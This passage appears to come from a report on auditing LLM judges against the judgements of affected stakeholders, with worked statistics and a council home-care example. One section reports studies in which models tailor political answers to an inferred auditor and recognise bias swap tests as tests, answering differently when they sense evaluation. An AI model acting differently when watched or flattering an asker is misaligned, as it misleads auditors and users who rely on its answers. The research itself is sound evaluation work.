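The effect of changing the weights on a plan's score is zero if the weights stay fixed or if everyone is equally satisfied. It is large when some people do well and others badly. In the council's example, moving 0.05 of the weight from the other two people to the third lowers plan A's score by 0.035 but raises plan B's by only 0.005.

To measure the drift, the researchers had Gemini report each traveller's satisfaction and weight separately. Changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores, so most of the instability came from other sources, mainly the satisfaction estimates. But the effect was large for some plans. In one plan for five people, Gemini rated their satisfaction at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. In one version, it gave the two unhappy travellers more weight than usual, which lowered the score from about 4.4 to 3.7. Nobody can directly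 observe the weights implicit in a single overall score, and they may differ from those a model reports on request.

Their remedy, DECOMPR, sets the weights from the travellers' requests before the judge sees any plan. A program gives more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet, and the judge then assesses each traveller separately. In an illustration with three travellers, the one with four firm requirements gets a weight of 0.67, and the other two get 0.24 and 0.09. A plan that serves that first traveller badly scores 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights.

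The researchers also used these scores to train a trip-planning model. Its plans served groups better than those of a model trained on an ordinary judge's scores (7.07 against 6.50) and were fairer (49.8 against 46.4). The fairness score before training was 48.1, so training on the ordinary judge's scores made the plans less fair. DECOMPR also uses code to check some requirements, so the fixed weights may not account for all of the improvement.

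Fixing the weights makes the scores consistent without making the weights legitimate. Averaging many runs doesn't make them legitimate either, because it only reveals the judge's usual weights. Zheng and colleagues accept that their weights "may not be uniquely correct" and that there is no objective target for a judge to find. Their rule also favours people who ask for more. If a council used it, an applicant who listed four firm requirements would count for more than one who was too polite or resigned to list any. Equal weights would be just as consistent, so the council would have to explain why it chose one rule over the other.

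### Raters are not the people affected

Estimates of how well something serves a person often come from someone else. Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters using a dataset in which four raters compared the same answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and chose an overall winner. They predicted each rater's overall choice with a rule that picks an answer only if it is better on at least one quality and worse on none. The rule was wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when it used the rater's own scores for the three qualities, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' scores. The gap was similar when it used one other rater's scores instead of the average.

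Raters may adjust their scores to fit the answer they already prefer, which would make their own scores unusually good predictors of that preference and explain part of the contrast. Even so, people doing the same paid task were often poor substitutes for one another, and a rater who has never needed home care is unlikely to be a better substitute for Joan.

Relying on experts doesn't fully remove this conflict. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers rated messages as more empathetic than experts did and agreed poorly with them, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The experts knew the psychological frameworks that the study used as its standard, but a message can meet that standard without comforting the person who receives it.

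What raters think about while they work may also affect their labels. In the preliminary study *Activating the Annotator* (2026), prompting raters to draw on their own experience made them more sensitive to harm and their labels more varied. A model did the prompting, so it may have influenced how the raters understood their own experience.

### Averages that hide strong preferences

The paired choices that train reward models show what people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, 60 value summaries that open with diagnoses at 0.6 and summaries that open with daily life at 0.5. The other 40 value opening with diagnoses at 0 and opening with daily life at 1. If everyone chooses their favourite, diagnoses win by 60 to 40, but the average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for opening with daily life.

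Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the ratio between the best possible average benefit and the one achieved the *distortion*. In this example it is 1.94. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

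Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. The limit is about 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 5 when $\beta$ is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse because someone who always picks the better answer could care about the difference a little or a great deal, while someone who wavers between the two shows that the difference is small.

A model can also do well on average while serving one group badly. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard preference training implicitly works like a *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. This favours answers that most people find acceptable, and the survey warns of "minority erasure", in which rare but important preferences disappear.

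Brodkey and colleagues tested how much groups can lose, using people's ratings of four coffees and simulating one comparison per person. With a method that is optimal when everybody receives the same treatment, the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.28, meaning the group got about 78% of the benefit its own best fixed choice would have provided. Their method learns which groups prefer what and serves them differently, which reduced the distortion to 1.08 and raised the share to about 93%. A chatbot can treat groups differently in this way, but a council with one queue for home care has to use a single order for everyone.

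### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A model can't give weight to knowledge that is missing from its training data. In the essay *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, a researcher at Cornell University argues that English and Western institutions dominated the early internet, leaving much traditional and local knowledge undigitised. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) describes a practical result in South Africa, where most of the teachers interviewed had tried using AI tools in local languages and could not get usable answers. Teachers elsewhere could often correct an unsuitable answer by adding their own cultural knowledge, but the South African teachers had too little to build on.

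Models rarely argue from personal experience, even when people write about theirs. In the comments on US regulations that Spangher and colleagues studied, experience supported 5.8% of the public's claims but 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's. Arguments about values made up 26.6% of the public's arguments and 4.5% of the model's, while arguments about procedure made up 15.7% and 60.3%, respectively. Safety made up three-quarters of labour unions' claims but 6% of the models'. These are older models, but a model used as a judge that gave such reasons as little weight would undervalue much of what workers and patients say.

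Some of what people value is also hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used 7,236 generated stories to compare a fuller model of preferences with one limited to criteria people can articulate. The limited model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the fuller one favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Each ranked the other's top story about tenth. A better rubric for care summaries could require the model to include hobbies, but it might not convey why singing with the same people every week matters more to Joan than a hobby she could do alone.

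### Preferences that may not be settled

The discussion so far assumes that people have preferences for a model to match. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the data developers use to train models also contains such answers. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

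The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common the problem is.

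In a second dataset, where people rated requests to a model for harmfulness, excluding the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. That may be right, but a person who rates almost everything near 100 will also look consistent, because the scale leaves little room to vary. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

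Some stated preferences are still real. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a real preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do. If Joan mentions the choir again next month, in answer to a different question, the council has good reason to believe her. Her view is probably more settled than a paid rater's opinion of a greeting, because she has lived with the loss.

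### Should a model match stakeholders at all?

A value gap doesn't show whether the model or the stakeholders should change. Stakeholders may be misinformed, like an applicant who turns down physiotherapy without knowing it would prevent falls. Their preferences may also have adapted to bad circumstances, a problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A person who has been housebound for years may stop asking to go out, and a model that matched her stated wishes would record a smaller need.

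Stakeholders can also be self-interested or prejudiced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most would say yes, but that doesn't settle whether the model should do it, since the stories' writers have a claim too. The researchers also warn that if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes or demeaning images, a model trained on their ratings will cause harm.

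Some evaluations are useful only because they are independent of the people they affect. Students have a stake in their marks and restaurant owners in their hygiene ratings, but an employer would learn nothing from a mark that just matched what the student wanted. Similarly, Joan and Leonard each have a reason to rate their own need above the other's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people most affected by a harm tend to know more about its effects, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to give their judgements more weight. In a talk at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Iason Gabriel objected that the usual aims for AI neglect the need to justify its operation to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, develops this view and argues that neither following human intentions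 nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" is a sufficient aim. Gabriel would have AI follow principles that come from a fair process.

Fair processes have their own difficulties. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares letting affected people decide with deferring to experts in ethics, and suggests that neither may be enough alone. Participation also doesn't guarantee equal influence. Spangher and colleagues found that companies' and law firms' comments to US agencies concentrate on the economic and legal arguments the agencies have to address, while individuals' comments are spread over many concerns and are harder to engage with.

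Still, stakeholders' faults don't justify a model's default weights. Those weights come from whatever text the developer collected and from the choices of paid raters, and they can match some groups' judgements better than others'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, "not society's preferences". A default is not neutral just because nobody chose it. To defend one, developers would need to know what the weights are and give reasons for them.

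Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that models should follow standards that suit their role and that the relevant stakeholders have negotiated, rather than anyone's raw preferences. An exam marker and a personal assistant would then have different duties. Students would have a say in what the exam should reward without choosing their own marks. The proposal is general, though, and doesn't cover how to settle a negotiation that fails.

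Different stakeholders may have authority on different questions. Joan is the best source on how much the choir matters to her, and a summary that leaves this out will lead the officer to misjudge what she has lost. A clinician probably knows more about her risk of another fall. Neither should decide alone how her claim compares with Leonard's.

Equal weights may be unfair in that comparison. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If there is one place and Joan's claim is only slightly stronger than Leonard's, always choosing Joan means his claim has no effect, while a lottery weighted towards her gives him a chance. Others would give the place to whoever needs it most. The council has to choose between these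 rules, and if it leaves the weights to the model, it can't explain to Leonard why he didn't get the place.

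## How is the gap between model and stakeholder judgements measured?

A council that wants to defend a model's weights, or replace them with its own, first has to measure how far the model's judgements are from those of the people they affect. In the basic method, people and the model judge the same cases, and an auditor compares the results. But several common ways of comparing them make the model look closer to people than it is.

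### Choosing the cases and the people

An audit begins with a particular decision and the people it affects. For example, a council that uses a model to summarise care requests needs to know whether an officer who reads only the summaries would rank the requests as applicants would after reading the full files. It would consult applicants, their families and care officers.

General tests of LLM judges can't replace a direct comparison with stakeholders' judgements, because a model's rank depends heavily on the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on three standard benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers and 20th on one that tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer.

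The auditor then draws a random sample of real files and adds extra files from small groups that the sample might miss. Several members of each group judge every file, so that the auditor can tell whether a difference from the model reflects the group's view or one person's. Joan should judge her own summary, since other people are often poor substitutes, but a panel of other home-care users has to judge it too.

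In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human rater often needs only about 100 cases, with at least three human ratings each. For three groups, that would mean about 900 ratings. The council should keep every individual rating so that it can compare the full spread of answers (for example, with the earth mover's distance) as well as the averages.

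Raters shouldn't know which summaries came from a model, or which model wrote them, because their expectations can affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. People who read an overstated description rated the model as more useful and intelligent before they used it. The difference narrowed after three tasks but did not disappear. The description had no effect on the quality of the work they produced.

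The model should also be blind to the human ratings and to what the auditor is testing, and it should get the same files and instructions as in real use. The council should choose a prompt before it runs these cases. If it tries five prompts and reports the one whose results best match the applicants' judgements, some of that agreement will be due to chance.

### The human baseline

Next, the auditor measures how closely members of each group agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a method that leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with everyone else. The method requires the same people to rate every case, which would be demanding for frail applicants.

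The test that Omar and colleagues propose allows different people to rate different cases. For each case, a program draws three human ratings and measures the agreement among them. It then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and measures agreement again. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the model's rating included must stay above 0.56. The program repeats this on many random resamples of the cases, and the model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

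Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people share little judgement for a model to match.

A weakness of their test is that it pools everyone's ratings, so a model can pass by following the largest group. If the panel has 50 care officers and 10 applicants, a model that judges exactly like an officer will probably pass. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest testing each group separately when the aim is to represent all of them.

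### What to report

Three results are needed for each group. The first is the average difference. If $m_i$ is the model's score for case $i$ and $h_{gi}$ is the average score from group $g$, then over $n$ cases it is

$$d_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_{gi})$$

If the gap is calculated as the model's score minus the group's, a negative value means that the model scores lower than the group. An auditor also needs a measure of rank agreement, such as a correlation, and a breakdown of the differences by the kind of person each case concerns.

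Suppose a panel of home-care users and a model both rate the need in five files from 1 to 5.

| File | Panel's average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average difference is −1. If the council uses only the order of the files, the difference does no harm. If it gives care to everyone who scores 4 or more, three people would get care under the panel's scores and one under the model's. Scores also differed for the stories about Xichangana life, which models scored far higher than the Xichangana did.

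As in the hiring studies, an average difference of zero can also hide gaps in opposite directions, which the breakdown would reveal.

For verdicts such as "A is better", researchers often report how often the model and a person agree. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance:

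$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On the chatbot benchmark, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 85%. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if A and B each won half the time. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa figure apparently includes them. Either way, raw agreement overstates how well these models' judgements match people's.

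### Why a pooled label misleads

Many studies combine people's ratings into one *pooled label*, usually the median, and treat it as the right answer. Suppose five officers rate a summary 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and two applicants rate it 1 and 2. The median is 4, so a model that also rates it 4 appears to have made no error, although both applicants thought the summary was bad.

Pooling ratings also makes the comparison between models and people unfair, even within a single group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in software engineering, where researchers use models to rate code summaries, code readability, and the short messages programmers write to explain a change. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's rating. Researchers often compare a model's agreement with the median to people's agreement with one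 another, which gives the model an advantage.

One comparison used 400 messages that six people had rated for how well they explained the reason for a change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating on these was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Much of GPT-4's apparent advantage came from comparing it with the median but comparing people with one another. When He et al. compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

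Even with a fair target, choosing cases on which people disagree lowers the human score. If two raters give a summary 1 and 5, a third who had no part in selecting it will often give a score in between, which is closer to their median than their scores are to each other. He et al. tested this by putting a person in the model's place. On code summaries that the other two raters disagreed about, this person seemed to beat them by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so the way the cases were selected is enough to explain its apparent superiority on them.

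Over all cases, the best model from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, though in some comparisons the difference was small or not significant. Newer models did not consistently do better. On summaries to whose content all three people gave the same rating, agreement with that rating ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 matches random scoring and 1 matches the agreement among people. For case $i$, let $C_i$ be the average distance between two people's ratings, $D_i$ the average distance between the model's rating and a person's, and $R_i$ the average distance between a random rating and a person's. The score is

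$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i)$$

Their example has three cases, and random ratings that are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5.

| People's ratings | $C_i$ | $R_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Model's rating | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | no effect |

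The model scores 0.60. The last case has no effect on the score because people disagreed about it more than random ratings would. Leaving out such cases is sensible if the disagreement is noise, but it makes the score a poor measure of a value gap. If applicants rate a summary 1 and officers rate it 5, the formula would drop that disagreement, which may be what the council needs to know about. The score is safer to use within one group at a time.

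### Where models do match people

On some tasks, models can agree with human experts as well as the experts agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three trained experts compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and mark it right, partly right or wrong. Pairs of experts agreed with an average kappa of 0.801. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Han and colleagues then compared each model's kappa with the experts' and placed 27 models in their top tier. Of these, 23 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and four agreed slightly better.

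This is good evidence that models can replace trained people for that job. The comparison was fair because it compared each model with individual experts instead of a pooled label. But the reference answer already defined what counted as correct, and the experts had passed a pilot that required 80% accuracy, so there was little room for differences in values. A council could reasonably expect a model to check whether a summary gets the number of Joan's falls right, but the result provides no evidence about whether the model weighs her falls and her choir as she would.

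### Agreement among models

Human ratings are slow to collect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings from several models can be trusted instead when the models agree. It used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer on three rubrics. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

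| Rubric | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective because raters could check whether an answer met the requirements of the task. They call the other two rubrics subjective, but these labels are debatable, since whether an answer invents facts sounds like a factual question. On the two subjective rubrics, models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. An auditor who saw only the models' scores would find as much agreement as in a human panel and could easily conclude that the models were reliable.

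Adding more models helps only up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, a held-out person's scores correlated at about 0.43 with the average of the other two people's. The figure was about 0.25 for one model and about 0.38 for the average of all five. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more similar models would raise it to at most about 0.40. Averaging cancels only errors that differ between models, so shared errors remain. On task quality, two models were enough to pass the human baseline. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with twelve models in seven languages, where majority votes did no better than the best single model.

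Mukherjee and colleagues also examined answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In their examples, models judged whether an answer was medically complete, while people cared whether patients could afford the advice and whether it reassured them. The models agreed about what makes a good answer, so a council that polled five of them about Joan's summary might get five approvals, all for the same reason.

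### Order, length and wording

Some differences between a model's judgements and people's judgements come from how the auditor presents the cases. The auditor should remove those differences before calling the rest a value gap.

Bias from the order in which summaries are shown is the easiest to test. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, showing each pair in both orders. When the models had to choose a winner, they contradicted themselves in 24% to 53% of pairs by picking the same position both times. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, so the bias reversed when the researchers moved the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom. Judgements of long texts can be just as inconsistent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge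 for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

Norman and colleagues found that position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the order, varies widely between models. The favoured position won 50.2% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.2% with the small Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both strongly biased but gave almost identical verdicts when asked again.

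Zarei and colleagues reduced contradictions by 44% to 65% by letting the models answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion before giving a verdict. Some of that reduction comes from the "equal" verdicts, since two of them count as consistent. A council that has to rank everyone would still need a way to break ties.

Studies disagree about how much length affects models' verdicts. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, the figure fell to 57%. But Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 models, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. That is surprisingly low, because people also tend to prefer longer answers, so even an accurate judge should show some relation. It is more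 useful to measure whether a model prefers length more than people do, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve models did.

The measured gap also depends on how the prompt is written. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the ranking of model judges changed across three versions of a prompt. When they asked models to explain their verdicts, putting each criterion in a separate request lowered every model's agreement with people. Models could also write explanations that supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. A convincing explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that applicants would agree with its verdict.

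### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

An auditor could try to work out how much weight a model gives each criterion by having it score summaries on several criteria and give each summary an overall verdict, then regressing the verdicts on the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* with four models that are now old. The models compared chatbots' answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

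On average, the five scores left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained, even when the regression allowed criteria to interact. The figure was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and around 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered without reasoning first. The regression can't show whether the unexplained variation is noise or reflects qualities outside the five criteria. The criteria were also hard to tell apart. When the researchers used the scores to rank chatbots, most pairs of criteria gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations above 0.93. If a model's scores for "clinical risk" and "quality of life" always rise and fall together, a regression can't show how much each one affects the verdict.

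### Does the model recognise the audit?

A model might also answer an auditor differently from an ordinary user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, between 70% and 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

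The models clearly adapt to what users say about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the ordinary result is also partly an adaptation, because models infer that an academic is asking and expects a left-leaning answer. When asked who was likely to be asking, models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. In 75% of cases, they also identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that these reports may not describe what produced the original answers. Telling the models that a university researcher was asking changed little, which fits the proposed explanation but would also happen if the models ignored this kind of information.

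Swap tests are easy to recognise. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes the replication by Vohra and Ravikiran mentioned earlier, which tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other recent models. When the models were given one application under four names and could rank candidates as equal, they ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models take special care over race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the names among applications of different quality, only 2% of the models' answers suggested such a test. Auditors should therefore mix the altered files with ordinary ones.

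### What a swap test cannot detect

A swap test that finds no difference might be too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding artificial bias to the models' rankings. They recovered large biases accurately but couldn't reliably detect the smallest ones. They also caught an error of their own. With reworded instructions, applications under Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but those names were on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

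The result also applies only to the attribute and signal that the auditor changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group, such as a name or a dialect, led to only partly overlapping changes. A low rate of changed answers does not guarantee fairness, as *Belief-Sim* (2026) points out, because bias can also work through other facts in the file. Suppose the model gives a lower priority to anyone whose daughter visits, and women's files mention such visits more often. Changing "Joan" to "Peter" leaves the visits in the file, so both versions get the same low priority.

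A swap test misses a weighting applied equally to everyone, which is its most important limit for measuring a value gap. An auditor can find such a weighting by changing the content of the file instead of the name. For example, a panel of applicants and the model could both rate need from 1 to 5, with and without the sentence about losing the choir.

| File | Panel | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, with the choir | 4.5 | 3.1 |
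| Peter, with the choir | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Joan, without it | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Peter, without it | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Swapping the names changes nothing, but adding the choir raises the applicant panel's rating by 1.5 points and the model's by 0.1. The choir does affect the model's rating, but only about a fifteenth as much as it affects the panel's. This method works only for facts that the auditor thinks of changing, so the audit should start by asking applicants what matters to them, as the researchers in Devon did with patients.

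### What evaluators should document

A reader can't interpret an audit without knowing how the evaluators made these choices. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for anyone who uses an LLM judge. It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself.

Many of the questions are technical, such as which model and version the evaluators used, which prompts they tried, when they stopped adjusting them and how they calculated the final score. Evaluators should also say whether they changed the criteria after seeing how the judge performed, and whether they break down the results instead of averaging everything together. Other questions concern values, such as how the task affects different populations, whether anyone should measure the concept at all, what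 the criteria miss, whose values they "embed", and what harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong result. The criteria for the council's summaries miss the choir, for example.

The questions under the heading "stakeholders" cover the context of use, the audience for the results and the evaluators' own backgrounds. A council could answer all of them without speaking to any applicants, so it should also report which affected groups judged the cases, how many people from each group took part, how closely they agreed with one another, and how far the model's judgements differed from each group's.

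## Can the bias be corrected in the scores or in the model?

A council that has measured a gap can adjust the figures it reports or try to change how its LLM judge behaves. Adjusting the figures is better understood and may need only a few hundred human judgements. But it doesn't change any individual decision, so it doesn't help an applicant whose summary the judge got wrong.

### Correcting an average with a small audit

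Suppose a judge checks whether each of 10,000 care summaries covers what the applicant said mattered most, and approves 70% of them. The council picks 500 of the summaries at random and asks those applicants to check their own. The table compares the applicants' verdicts with the judge's.

| | Applicant approves | Applicant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 55% | 15% |
| Judge rejects | 5% | 25% |

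*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sets of verdicts. It takes the judge's average on all the cases and adds the average difference between human and judge on the audited ones. Let $p$ be the judge's approval rate on all the cases, $p_{\text{audit}}$ its approval rate on the audited ones, and $h_{\text{audit}}$ the applicants' approval rate on the audited ones. The estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = p + (h_{\text{audit}} - p_{\text{audit}})$$

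The judge alone approved 15% of the audited summaries and the applicant alone approved 5%, so the correction subtracts 10 points and the estimate is 60%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out how uncertain such an estimate is. Let $a$ be the share of cases that only the judge approves and $b$ the share that only the applicant approves. With $N$ cases and $m$ audits, the variance is

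$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{m}$$

(They average the judge's verdicts over the unaudited cases only, which makes almost no difference here.) The first term is 0.000021 and the second is 0.00038, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit. The estimate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points. The 500 applicants' verdicts alone would give a margin of 4.3 points.

The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore help about as much as asking another 100 applicants. A tuned version of the method does better by giving the verdicts less than full weight. The best weight in this example is about 0.59, which reduces the margin to 3.5 points and helps about as much as asking another 230 applicants. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge if the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is at least 0.4,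 and leaving it out if the figure is below 0.2. In the council's audit the squared correlation is 0.34, even though the judge and the applicants agree on 80% of the summaries.

Chen and colleagues tried the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For each pairing, they used the human votes on a random 10% of the cases and verdicts from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, on all of them. They repeated this with 1,000 random samples. Their intervals should have contained Claude's true win rate 90% of the time. Without correction, the intervals for several combinations of judge and pairing never contained it, but with the tuned correction, they did about 90% of the time.

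However, the corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. Without any judge, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would have given narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. The correction prevented confident mistakes, but these judges' accuracy was too close to chance to save any human effort.

Even a precise correction applies only to the average. Of the council's 10,000 summaries, the judge approves about 1,500 that the applicant wouldn't, and the applicant would approve about 500 that the judge doesn't. The audit estimates these numbers but can't identify which summaries outside the sample are affected. If Joan's is one of the 1,500, it stays approved. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to measures of ranking quality, but correcting the measure doesn't change anyone's place in the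 ranking.

The result also depends on who does the audit. If care officers had checked the 500 summaries, the council would have estimated how many summaries care officers approve.

### Small groups and weak judges

A random sample of 500 includes only about 40 people from a group that makes up 8% of applicants. If the pattern of disagreement is the same, the correction for that group is uncertain by about 13.5 points either way, so an estimate of 60% would mean anything from about 46% to 74%. To get within five points, the council would need about 290 audits from that group. It therefore has to oversample small groups and give their audits less weight when it estimates the average for all applicants.

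Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, automate this choice. Their program uses the first human ratings to identify the groups whose ratings a model predicts worst, then collects more ratings from those groups. GPT-5.2 was least accurate at predicting the ratings of people over 50. The table shows the error in the estimated average rating, in percentage points.

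| | Over-50s, random audit | Over-50s, targeted audit | All age groups, random audit | All age groups, targeted audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 13.6 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

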